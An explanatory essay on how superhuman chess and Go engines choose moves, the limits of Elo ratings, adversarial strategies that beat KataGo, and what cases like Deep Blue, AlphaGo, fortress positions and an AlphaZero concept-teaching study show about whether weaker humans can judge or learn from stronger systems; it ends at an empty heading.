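# Judging, detecting and beating superhuman chess and Go programs

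## How engines play and what "superhuman" means

Chess and Go are board games for two players, with no dice and no hidden information. An engine is a program that plays such a game and scores its positions. Engines passed the best humans at chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go followed in 2016, when DeepMind's engine AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of his generation, by four games to one. People still play both games. They study with engines, cheat with them, try to catch the cheats, and occasionally beat the engines. Chess players have done this for decades, and their experience shows what a weaker party can do about a system that outplays it. Much of that experience concerns oversight, in which the weaker party checks and corrects the stronger system's work.

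Here, "superhuman" means only that an engine is stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. It may still make gross errors, partly because of how engines pick their moves.

### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves (search) and scores the positions it reaches (evaluation). The basic form of search is minimax. Suppose White has two moves to choose from. After the first, Black's replies lead to positions worth +3 and −1 to White; after the second, to positions worth +0.5 and +0.2. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth −1 and the second +0.2, and the engine plays the second. A refinement called alpha-beta search reduces the work. Once the engine has calculated that the second move guarantees +0.2, a single reply worth −1 rules out the first move, and the engine can skip the other replies to it.

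Even so, the tree of moves grows too fast for an engine to search every line deeply. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, plain minimax, which examines every move, would reach a depth of eight or perhaps ten half-moves at millions of positions a second (a half-move is one move by one player). Engines get further by pruning, which means using rules of thumb to drop unpromising moves, and by searching forcing moves such as checks more deeply than the rest. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 followed about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, out of the 20 to 40 that a position usually offers. That comes to 1.5^50, or about 640 million positions, whereas following 30 moves each time would mean 30^50, a number with 74 digits. This selective search can make Stockfish overlook a short forced checkmate that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth.

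The other half of the engine is the evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluation in the 2016 Stockfish as a weighted sum. Programmers chose features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and gave each a weight, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The sum is accurate only in quiet positions, so the engine first plays out any pending captures and checks. Stockfish now evaluates with a small neural network, a function with many numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. According to Stockfish's notes on version 19 (5 September 2026), the training set has hundreds of billions of positions, with scores from a network of Leela, another chess engine.

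Engines give evaluations in pawns, a unit from the time when evaluations mostly reflected material. Stockfish's developers have since tied the unit to results: +1.00 means that White has a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means equal chances for both sides and a nearly certain draw. They fitted this scale to fast games of Stockfish against itself, so it describes two equal engines, and two club players may get quite different results from the same position. Chess broadcasts show the number beside the board, and a 2019 essay in The New Atlantis observed that amateurs watching at home may "know" a better move than the grandmasters without knowing why it is better.

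### The rules of Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it along the grid lines. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group then comes off the board.

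A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it when its owner answers correctly. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, an attacker would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties and could not stay. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, although its stones may still be on the board.

A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player receives compensation, typically 7.5 points. The Tromp–Taylor rules, which programmers wrote for computers, don't include the removal of dead stones, so a dead stone still counts unless a player has captured it. Under these rules, a player who passes too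 early can lose territory that any human opponent would have conceded.

### Networks, visits and self-play

Nobody managed to write a good evaluation for Go by hand. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the knowledge had to come from machine learning. AlphaGo learned at first from databases of games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself (self-play). AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

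Engines of this family have a neural network with two outputs. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from the position. (They are usually two parts of one network.) A tree search combines them. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out the procedure for KataGo, the open-source Go engine that he created. Each step of the search, called a visit, starts at the current position and walks down the tree of moves examined so far. At every fork it takes the move with the highest total of

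V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + N)

where V is the average value found below that move so far, P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits the move has received, and T is the number of visits to all the moves at that fork. At the end of the walk the search adds one new position to the tree, the value network scores it, and the averages above it change.

Suppose T is 100. One move has P = 0.6, V = 0.52 and 80 visits, which gives a total of 0.60. Another has P = 0.05, V = 0.50 and a single visit, which gives 0.78, so the next visit goes to the second move. Its bonus shrinks as its visits increase, so the search will keep returning to it only if its V is good. Under Wu's settings, an unvisited move starts about 0.2 below the value of the current position. If the move has P = 0.001, that position needs roughly 33,000 visits before the move's bonus closes the gap. A good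 move to which the policy network gives a very low P can therefore go unexamined even in a search that is long by ordinary standards.

When the search ends, the engine normally plays the move with the most visits. An engine without search plays directly from the policy network. This search method is far more selective than the older one. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

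Training begins with a network of random numbers, which plays random moves. The engine plays itself, using search for both sides, and scores the finished game as z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The first part pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy's probabilities p towards π, the shares of visits that the moves received. Search usually picks better moves than the policy network alone, so the policy learns to produce at once what previously took a search. A search with the improved policy is stronger again, and the cycle repeats. In chess, AlphaZero passed the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of this on thousands of specialised chips. KataGo's first main run took 19 days on at most 28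 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

### Elo ratings and their limits

The Elo rating is a number for playing strength. If two players' ratings differ by d, the stronger one should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a gap of 400, the power of ten is 0.1 and E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. For a gap of 800 it is 0.01, and E is 0.99. In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen led the human chess list with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, as ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) reported. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.52 for Carlsen against either of them.

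Engines also have ratings, based on games against other engines. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, a rating list for chess engines, put Stockfish 18 at 3612 in February, running on one processor. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the same version at 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions, and at 3829 in a related variant called Chess324. Another engine, Reckless, leads the Fischer random list with 4101. These ratings are a poor guide to how engines would score against humans, because a rating compares players within one pool, as the chess site Lichess tells its users. If they were on the human scale, Carlsen could expect about one point per hundred games against an engine rated 3612 and about one point in 1,700 games against one rated 4093. The engine lists also differ from each other in opponents, time limits and starting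 positions.

Linking the human and engine rating pools would require games between the two in which the humans at least sometimes avoid defeat. Stockfish's FAQ calls rating the engine on the human scale "an almost impossible task" for this reason. One way around this is to give the human a head start, such as an extra piece, and see how large it has to be for the human to sometimes avoid defeat.

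Frequent draws also compress rating gaps at the top. The FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing result that the formula converts to a gap of only about 60 points. AlphaZero's result against Stockfish, 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, converts to 100 points. Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 44 points for Stockfish 19 over Stockfish 18, which is substantial by these standards.

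*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) makes the most careful attempt to place a Go engine on the human rating scale. It starts with ELF OpenGo, an engine that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and assumes that ELF would win at least 90% of games against the best human, who was then rated 3845. It then uses games between engines to estimate KataGo's rating. Without search, KataGo's strongest network at the time was rated about 2738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits per move it reached about 3063, enough for the world's top 500. It was superhuman beyond 128 visits, and with 512 it reached about 4500. These estimates are uncertain because 20 straight wins are statistically compatible with a true win rate of 83%, and because the method assumes that rating gaps add up from one opponent to the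 next. But even if the starting figure were 400 points too high, KataGo with 512 visits would still have been ahead of every human. Since KataGo's strength depends so heavily on the number of visits, a claim that it is superhuman should include that number.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating is an average over the opponents a player happens to meet. If an engine scored 99% against each of 999 equally rated opponents but lost every game to one more with the same rating, its overall score would drop from 99% to 98.9%, and its rating by about 17 points. Schüle's list gives a margin of error of 11 points either way for Stockfish 18, so this weakness would hardly show, though it would matter a great deal to anyone who had to rely on the engine against that opponent.

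Worst-case strength is how well a player does against the opponent best suited to beat it. It is measured by exploitability, which is how much the best possible counter-strategy gains against the player, compared with perfect play on both sides. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate a Go engine's exploitability. Researchers can instead look for an opponent that beats the engine, which proves that the engine's exploitability is at least as large as that opponent's gain.

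Self-play can leave such holes open, even though the engine trains against an opponent adapted to its habits. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play converge on unexploitable play, but real training runs cover a tiny part of the game, mostly positions that the engine's own style leads to. Ratings also assume that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors and in Go at a very high level. Amateurs have beaten superhuman versions of KataGo with a strategy discovered by another program, which itself loses to amateurs.

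### What can settle whether a move was good

With perfect play from both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and most experts believe that the starting position is a draw. Strictly, a move is a mistake only if it changes that outcome. When an engine's evaluation drops from +0.46 to +0.30, the engine estimates that a win has become less likely in a game between two engines, but the outcome with perfect play may not have changed.

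Endgame tables record the correct result for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, including kings. Programmers built them by working backwards from checkmate. When Stockfish finds a forced route into a won table position, it gives a score close to 200 pawns, far outside the normal range. Go has a more limited tool, Benson's algorithm, which can prove that some groups are safe even if the opponent moves any number of times in a row. Most positions that people argue about are far too complicated for either tool.

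The result of the game is always available, and it is the only signal from outside the engine that self-play uses. But it is weak evidence about any single move. A player can blunder and still win if the opponent blunders back, and Wu points out that a whole game gives the value network only one noisy result to learn from. Researchers can compare engines by averaging results over thousands of games, but this works much less well for judging a particular position that occurred once.

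Deeper search is therefore the usual judge, and on average it is a good one. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's rating rises steadily as its visits are multiplied. They estimated that going from 1,600 visits to 80,000 adds more than 800 points to one of its older networks. By the Elo formula, the longer search would score 99% against the shorter. However, both searches use the same network, and a misjudgement built into it can persist even with much more search time. A different engine is a better check if its knowledge comes from a different source. Stockfish and Leela search in very different ways, but Stockfish's training data includes Leela's scores, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

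## Whether strong players can judge an engine's moves

Judging an engine's move can mean recognising it as good or bad, explaining why, or checking it with more time and better tools. These abilities don't always go together. A grandmaster may rightly feel that a move is strong but give the wrong reason, and an amateur with an engine on a phone can show that a move loses without understanding the position. Kasparov's match with Deep Blue and Lee Sedol's with AlphaGo contain examples of each ability working and failing, and what people believed at the time is unusually well recorded.

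### Kasparov and Deep Blue, 1997

In game 1 of the 1997 match, Deep Blue, already in a lost position, used its 44th move to send a rook to the far end of the board for no visible reason. Kasparov won a move later, but the rook move puzzled him, and he attributed it to "superior intelligence". According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the machine's designers later explained that a glitch had kept the program from selecting one of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random one. IBM's team fixed the bug before game 2. Some people think the move decided the match by making Kasparov overrate his opponent, but nobody can test that. The episode does show that an expert who expects deep play can read deep reasoning into a random move.

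In game 2 the puzzling moves were good. Deep Blue could have won two pawns with its queen, but it exchanged a pair of pawns (36.axb5) and then moved its bishop to a central square (37.Be4), where it shut out Black's counterplay. Programs of the time were known for grabbing material, and Kasparov suspected that a grandmaster had stepped in. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the chess journalist Albert Silver (2015) gave the position to three leading engines, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, and all of them chose 36.axb5. In *Deep Blue*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Corbit got 37.Be4 from the engine Rybka. A later contributor to the thread posted scores from Stockfish 14.1, which gave +2.28 for 37.Be4 and +0.64 for the queen move.

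Even a home computer of 1997 could have found the move. Another contributor to Corbit's thread ran Rebel 8.0, a program released in 1996, for an hour on an emulated old computer, and it found 37.Be4. An old version of Fritz did not. The contributor wondered whether Kasparov had formed his idea of what programs could do from Fritz, "a notorious pawn grabber". Two decades after the match, Kasparov wrote in his memoir *Deep Thinking*, "I was wrong and owe the Deep Blue team an apology." He had recognised at the board that the move was strong, but he was wrong about what kind of player could have produced it.

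John Nunn, a grandmaster, annotated the match for ChessBase's database, and his notes allow a somewhat more systematic test of recognition. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, compared Nunn's comments with Deep Blue's logs and with the analysis of Komodo 8, a far stronger engine. The table adds the 36th move of game 2 from Silver's 2015 article. Positive scores favour White; Deep Blue had Black in game 1 and White in game 2.

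| Deep Blue's move | Nunn's verdict | Komodo 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, 10...h6 | "Worse than useless"; prefers 10...a5 | Also prefers 10...a5, but scores the game as even |
| Game 1, 22...g4 | A desperate bid for activity in a bad position | The position was fine (−0.14) and the move spoiled it (+0.62) |
| Game 1, 33...Qb5 | A serious error | A mistake (+0.69); a rook move would have kept the balance (0.00) |
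| Game 2, 26.f4 | "A stunning move" | Prefers a quiet bishop move (+0.77) |
| Game 2, 36.axb5 | Right, and remarkable for a computer | The same choice (+0.84) |

Nunn did well here. His judgment clearly differs from Komodo's scores only over 22...g4, where he blamed the position and the scores indicate that the move was at fault. But he had plenty of time and could consult home programs. Silver chose the moments to compare, and did so for a company that sells Komodo. Komodo's scores are also somewhat imprecise as a standard. One of Silver's readers, who ran many engine matches, often saw the top programs' scores differ by 0.40 on the same position. Most importantly, Deep Blue was only about as strong as the world champion, so Nunn's results are weaker evidence about engines rated hundreds of points above any human.

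### The resignation in game 2

Kasparov ended game 2 with a mistake that may have lost him half a point. Deep Blue's 45th move, a rook to a6, left his queen under attack. Exchanging queens was hopeless, so he resigned. He could instead have moved the queen to e3, given up his bishop and aimed for perpetual check, an endless series of checks that draws the game. His friends told him so the next morning. The Independent's *Chess*, a column from that week, observed that Kasparov had resigned a drawn position, probably for the first time in his life. IBM's team had meanwhile had Deep Blue analyze the queen move, and after several minutes it also found a draw.

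Deep Blue also missed it during the game. Its log for the 45th move shows an advantage of about 1.6 pawns and a main line in which Kasparov exchanges queens. The strongest human and the strongest machine of the day both misjudged the position, and other people corrected them overnight using computers. One contributor to Corbit's thread recalled that several of them had "spent all night using every computer we had" before they could convince everyone else.

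Analysts still dispute whether Kasparov could have saved the second game in 1997. When Komodo 8 analysed the queen move in 2014, its score dropped from about +2 to +0.40 within seconds, and Silver concluded that Kasparov could have saved the game. A reader replied that a deeper search shows no perpetual check, and that Black could at best have reached an endgame with queens and rooks, a pawn down. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, a TalkChess thread from 2017, MikeGL examined a line in which White seems to win a piece. Stockfish 8 found a check for Black that saves the queen and wins a pawn, and it scored the result at 0.00. Another contributor insisted that White wins in every line, and a third that every line leads to a drawn seven-piece endgame. According to a post in the same thread, Kasparov's memoir now calls the final position lost.

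The engine evidence favours a draw but does not prove one. A contributor to Corbit's thread pointed out that an engine can give a score near zero because it has found a forced repetition, or simply because it has counted equal material. Even MikeGL wanted a deeper analysis on better hardware. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, before Stockfish evaluated positions with a neural network, so a present-day engine might well change the verdict.

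Like Kasparov, Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken his title, resigned too early against a machine. In 2002 he gave up game 6 of a match with the program Deep Fritz because he believed he was lost, but later analysis suggested that Fritz probably could not have forced a win. Both men had the skill to look for the drawing line, but perhaps each assumed that a machine so good at calculation would not have allowed one.

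### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, 2016

Go commentators faced a harder task with AlphaGo, because nobody in the room was clearly stronger than the program. Near the end of game 1, Michael Redmond, the only Western player to reach the top professional rank, told viewers that the game was still "very close". Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* describes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, shaking his head at this, because he knew that AlphaGo was winning. Lee soon resigned. Redmond may have been right about the score. AlphaGo learned from results and not from margins, so a lead of a few points can mean a nearly certain win. But humans usually judge a Go position by counting points, and in this case the audience could learn little from the count about who would win.

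Move 37 of game 2 is the best-known move of the match. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's. This is a common move called a shoulder hit, but AlphaGo played it one line further from the edge than players normally consider sensible. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *What was so great about Move 37*, the commentators went from "misclick" to "I don't understand" to "this is known to be bad", and were finally surprised that it worked. Fan Hui, the European champion, found the move odd at first and then beautiful. According to a Google Arts & Culture exhibit on the AlphaGo film, the move went "against all conventional teaching". DeepMind reported that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000.

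It is tempting to read this as experts recognising a great move after a short delay. However, they knew who had played it. Fan Hui had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 a few months earlier, and Lee had just lost game 1. Under those conditions a change of mind may reflect respect for the player as much as insight into the move. AlphaGo went on to win, but a win is weak evidence about any one move. The LessWrong commenter's view was that commentators at that moment were just making noises, since their rules of thumb had stopped working and nobody stronger was there to correct them. That is too harsh on people who had minutes to react, but nobody at the time offered a reason for move 37 that would have let other players find the next such move. (Whether experts can learn such ideas with proper teaching is a separate matter.)

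After game 2 a journalist asked Lee about AlphaGo's weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* reports that he laughed and said he supposed he had lost because he couldn't find any. He found one in game 4, which he won. His move 78 wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board, and the Chinese professional Gu Li, who was commentating, called it a divine move. Hassabis reported during the game that AlphaGo had gone wrong with its reply at move 79. AlphaGo still put its winning chances at around 70% then, and the estimate fell only at about move 87.

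AlphaGo had given move 78 a one in 10,000 chance of being played, the same as move 37. Such a move gets very few visits in the search, which may be why AlphaGo had no good answer ready. For the eight moves after move 78, anyone relying on the program's estimate would have been misled about who was ahead, while a strong professional looking at the board had seen that something important had happened. Gu Li's verdict needs qualifying, because in 2019 Lee attributed his win to a bug in AlphaGo and said that a direct answer should have dealt with the move. The experts recognised a move that troubled this engine, though not necessarily a sound one.

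### Fortresses

People regularly judge one class of chess positions, called fortresses, better than engines do. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break, however much extra material it has. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, another LessWrong post, gives an example in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but no way through. Black never has to capture anything and can draw by moving the king back and forth. The post calls the draw obvious even to people who have just learnt chess. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White, and the score falls only when the fifty-move rule comes within reach of its search. That rule makes a game a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. According to the post, Leela does no better.

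The engine gives a high evaluation because White still has the same extra material at the end of every line it searches. A deeper search reaches more positions of this kind and gives the same wrong answer. To find the draw by search alone, the engine would have to look ahead up to a hundred half-moves. A person instead notices that White has no move that changes anything and that the black king will always have a safe square.

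Stockfish's developers could probably reduce the problem but mostly haven't. A reply under the post explains that although methods for detecting fortresses exist, every change to Stockfish must first pass a test consisting of a large number of games between versions of the engine. Fortresses are rare in those games, so the detection code adds too little strength to justify its complexity. A weakness that hardly affects average results can therefore remain for years even when it is widely known.

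This is good evidence that a weaker player can correctly overrule a much stronger engine, but only in a narrow class of positions. The example is constructed. The author also describes a position from a puzzle site that he and a friend studied for hours and judged a draw because of a fortress ten moves ahead. The site marked their answer wrong, but when they stepped through the engine's line, its score drifted to a draw. They have since lost the position, so nobody else can check it. People also see fortresses where there are none, so anyone who overrules the engine whenever a position looks blocked will sometimes be wrong.

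### What players do with better advice

These examples show famous players judging famous moves, so they are a poor guide to how often players judge correctly. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024), in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, ran a controlled experiment at chess tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023. Each of 102 players saw 20 positions from real games and chose an evaluation of −2.4, −0.7, +0.7 or +2.4 pawns for each. Engine scores determined the right answer. After every ten positions, the players saw an adviser's answers to those ten and had four minutes to revise their own. The researchers then picked one answer per player at random, from before or after the advice, and paid $10 in vouchers if it was right.

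The two advisers were human. One was an International Master rated 2335, stronger than every participant, who had got 75% of the positions right. The other was an unrated casual player who had got 15% right, which is worse than guessing. In half of the experiment, players knew which adviser they were hearing from. In the other half, they knew only that it was equally likely to be either one. About half of the participants had an official rating, and those ratings averaged 1490, the level of an ordinary club player.

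Without advice, the stronger half of the players got about 41% of the positions right and the weaker half about 32%. After the master's advice, these figures rose to 50.8% and 42.5%. Both groups could have scored 75% by always following his advice.

Players rejected a lot of good advice from the master. When they knew the advice was his and their own answer differed, the stronger half kept their answer in 52.5% of cases and adopted his in 42.5%. The weaker half kept theirs in 46.8% and adopted his in 39.2%; most of the rest moved part of the way toward his. The master was right on 75% of the positions, so some refusals would have been justified. But players agreed with him on only 34 to 42% of positions, so even if he was right every time they agreed, he must also have been right in roughly six out of ten disagreements.

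To estimate how much accuracy the players lost, Bouacida and colleagues compared their results with the rule of following any adviser who is more accurate on average than the player. On the positions where the master advised, the rule would have made the weaker half of players 30 percentage points more accurate and the stronger half 22. Under this rule, most players would also follow anonymous advice, because it was equally likely to come from either adviser and so was 45% accurate on average, better than they managed alone. The researchers didn't plan this comparison in advance and estimated each player's accuracy from only 20 answers, so the figures are rough.

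The anonymous condition is the most relevant one for judging engines, because players had only the advice itself to go by. The researchers found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad, even though one adviser was right five times as often as the other. In their regression, players were only about 2 percentage points less likely to keep their own answer when the hidden adviser was the master, which was not a statistically significant difference. When players knew who was advising them, the gap was about 19 points, so they were reacting almost entirely to the adviser's rating.

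The study's design limits what this result shows. Players judged positions, not moves, and had 24 seconds per position to reconsider after seeing a number without reasons, so the study tested their trust in advice more than their ability to check it. Both advisers were also honest, and an adviser who tries to mislead raises further problems. Neither adviser was an engine, and players might have deferred more to one because they already treat engine analysis as the standard. Bouacida and colleagues name this comparison as a task for further studies. Still, tournament players with money at stake could not quickly tell correct evaluations from incorrect ones, and ignoring the master's advice hurt most the players who could have gained most from it.

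### Checking a move and finding one

A common hope for oversight is that checking is easier than finding, so someone who could never have found a strong move may still be able to confirm it once they see it. In chess this is true of only some moves, depending on the length of the proof that the move is strong.

An engine's moves are easier to judge when they force checkmate. Suppose an engine announces mate in five, and every attacking move is a check that leaves the defender only two legal replies. To verify the mate, a player follows the engine's move in each position and both replies to it. The defender replies four times before the mate, so there are 2^4, or 16, lines, which a club player can check by hand. Someone who has to find the mate doesn't know which attacking move to try. With 30 candidates at each turn and two replies to each, there are 30^5 × 2^4, or about 390 million, lines.

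Checking a winning line takes less work than finding it, but this helps a human less when the attacker plays quiet moves, which leave the defender many replies. If each side has 30 moves to choose from at every turn, checking a mate in five means following 30^4, or 810,000, lines, while finding it from scratch means searching about 20 trillion. Checking takes roughly the square root of the work, but no human can do it without a machine. For a plan that succeeds only after 40 more moves by each side, even checking would mean following about 10^59 lines.

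A positional sacrifice is among the hardest moves to check. The player gives up material for something lasting, such as control of important squares or a permanently unsafe enemy king, with no forced line that wins it back. The claim is that, of perhaps hundreds of reasonable continuations, most go well for the player and none goes badly. Longer searches and other engines can provide evidence, but the person checking has to trust them. Deep Blue's 37.Be4 is now uncontroversial because many engines prefer it, although nobody has proved that it wins.

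Refuting a bad move is often much easier than confirming a good one, because one strong reply is enough if its consequences are short and clear. People with ordinary computers could challenge Deep Blue's 45th move within a day because they could point to a specific queen move. But the argument over the final position has lasted because White has several ways to avoid the checks, and the resulting endgames are long. A claim that sounds easy to check, such as "Black has a perpetual check", may depend on a lot of unfinished analysis.

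A long game doesn't always need a long proof. A defender can prove a fortress by describing a set of positions, none of them checkmate, in which every move by the attacker has a reply that leads back into the set. If the set is small, a person can check this in a minute, and it settles the result for a game of any length. The pattern never changes, so the person doesn't have to search move by move as an engine does. Benson's algorithm for safe groups in Go relies on the same idea. Such proofs exist only for positions with a suitable pattern, and most middlegames have none.

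Complexity theory suggests that this difficulty is permanent. Because the ordinary board has a fixed size, theorists study how the difficulty grows by using generalised chess, which is played on an n by n board with more pieces. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that any algorithm for deciding whether a given position is a win takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

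Their theorem also bears on checking. Generalised chess is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. If every won position had a proof short enough to check quickly, meaning in time that grows only as a power of n, then every one of those other problems would have short proofs too. Hardly any complexity theorist believes that. A limit on the length of games makes the problem somewhat easier, but even then nobody expects every win to have a short proof. (A checker who can question two competing advisers may be able to get further, which is one motive for experiments with rival advisers.)

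The theorem concerns the worst positions on ever larger boards. Many useful moves on an ordinary board have explanations that a person can follow, and the theorem doesn't rule out that most do. But some wins on an ordinary board have very long proofs. In one endgame with seven pieces, checkmate takes 549 moves with best play on both sides. The endgame tables prove this. A program can instantly check any single entry against its neighbours, but the complete tables for seven pieces fill many terabytes.

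## Whether experts can learn what an engine knows

Players who can't check an engine's move at the board might still learn from it and judge later moves better. Learning here means doing better in new positions, without the engine's help, after studying its play. A player who has only memorised the engine's moves has no advantage once the opponent leaves the memorised line, so a test of learning has to use positions the player hasn't seen.

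McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns inside AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without human games. This overlap may be smaller in the parts of a network that matter most for its strength. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers (the first stages of its calculation), but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper ones.

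### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that humans lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers z, called activations. The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, given by a list v with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present.

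The researchers used AlphaZero's search to find such directions without naming a concept first. In each position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a list of weights v that makes v · z higher at every step of the selected line than at the same step of a rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most weights to zero.

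Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 1 and 4 in the rejected one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 would give scores of 5 and 1, so the second activation alone would distinguish the lines. One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 activations, and they added conditions from rejected lines that branch off later.

The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that appeared late in training. Many of the resulting directions were still useless because they fit only one position or described something every chess player knows, and two filters removed most of these.

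The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The same student improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. With a good concept, 50 passes through a small training set brought the student to a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps in self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

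The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and measured how accurately they could rebuild each concept's direction from each set. They kept a concept only if the error was consistently smaller with AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The second filter is only a proxy for novelty, because grandmasters may know an idea that is rare in their games.

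In one puzzle for such a concept, the grandmaster who tried it moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, lets Black chase it away with a pawn move to h6, and then retreats to e3. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The sacrifice works because the pawn move to h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, and without that move White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that the link between the two puzzles may not be clear.

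### The test with four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts that none of the others worked on. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

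| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

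All four players improved, but almost half of the total gain comes from the first, who started at zero and could only go up. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error is too small to match the breakdown. If scores are whole numbers, a net gain of 11 puzzles from eight rises, three ties and two falls implies a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The overall gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the published figure implies.

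A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. Anyone who has just studied a dozen strange solutions will suspect that the natural move in the next puzzle is wrong, and may score better without having learned any particular concept. The researchers raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. That is plausible, but the first player's score of zero suggests that such a hint could have helped.

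The AI student's experiment included a control, which the grandmasters' experiment also needed. Training on one concept's puzzles also made the student better at random positions from AlphaZero's games, so part of what it learned was general. To check for this in the grandmasters, a second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. World champions have little time for such experiments, and the researchers reasonably call their result a proof of concept. AlphaZero is proprietary, so other groups can't easily repeat the work, but the puzzles are public.

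### Go professionals after AlphaGo

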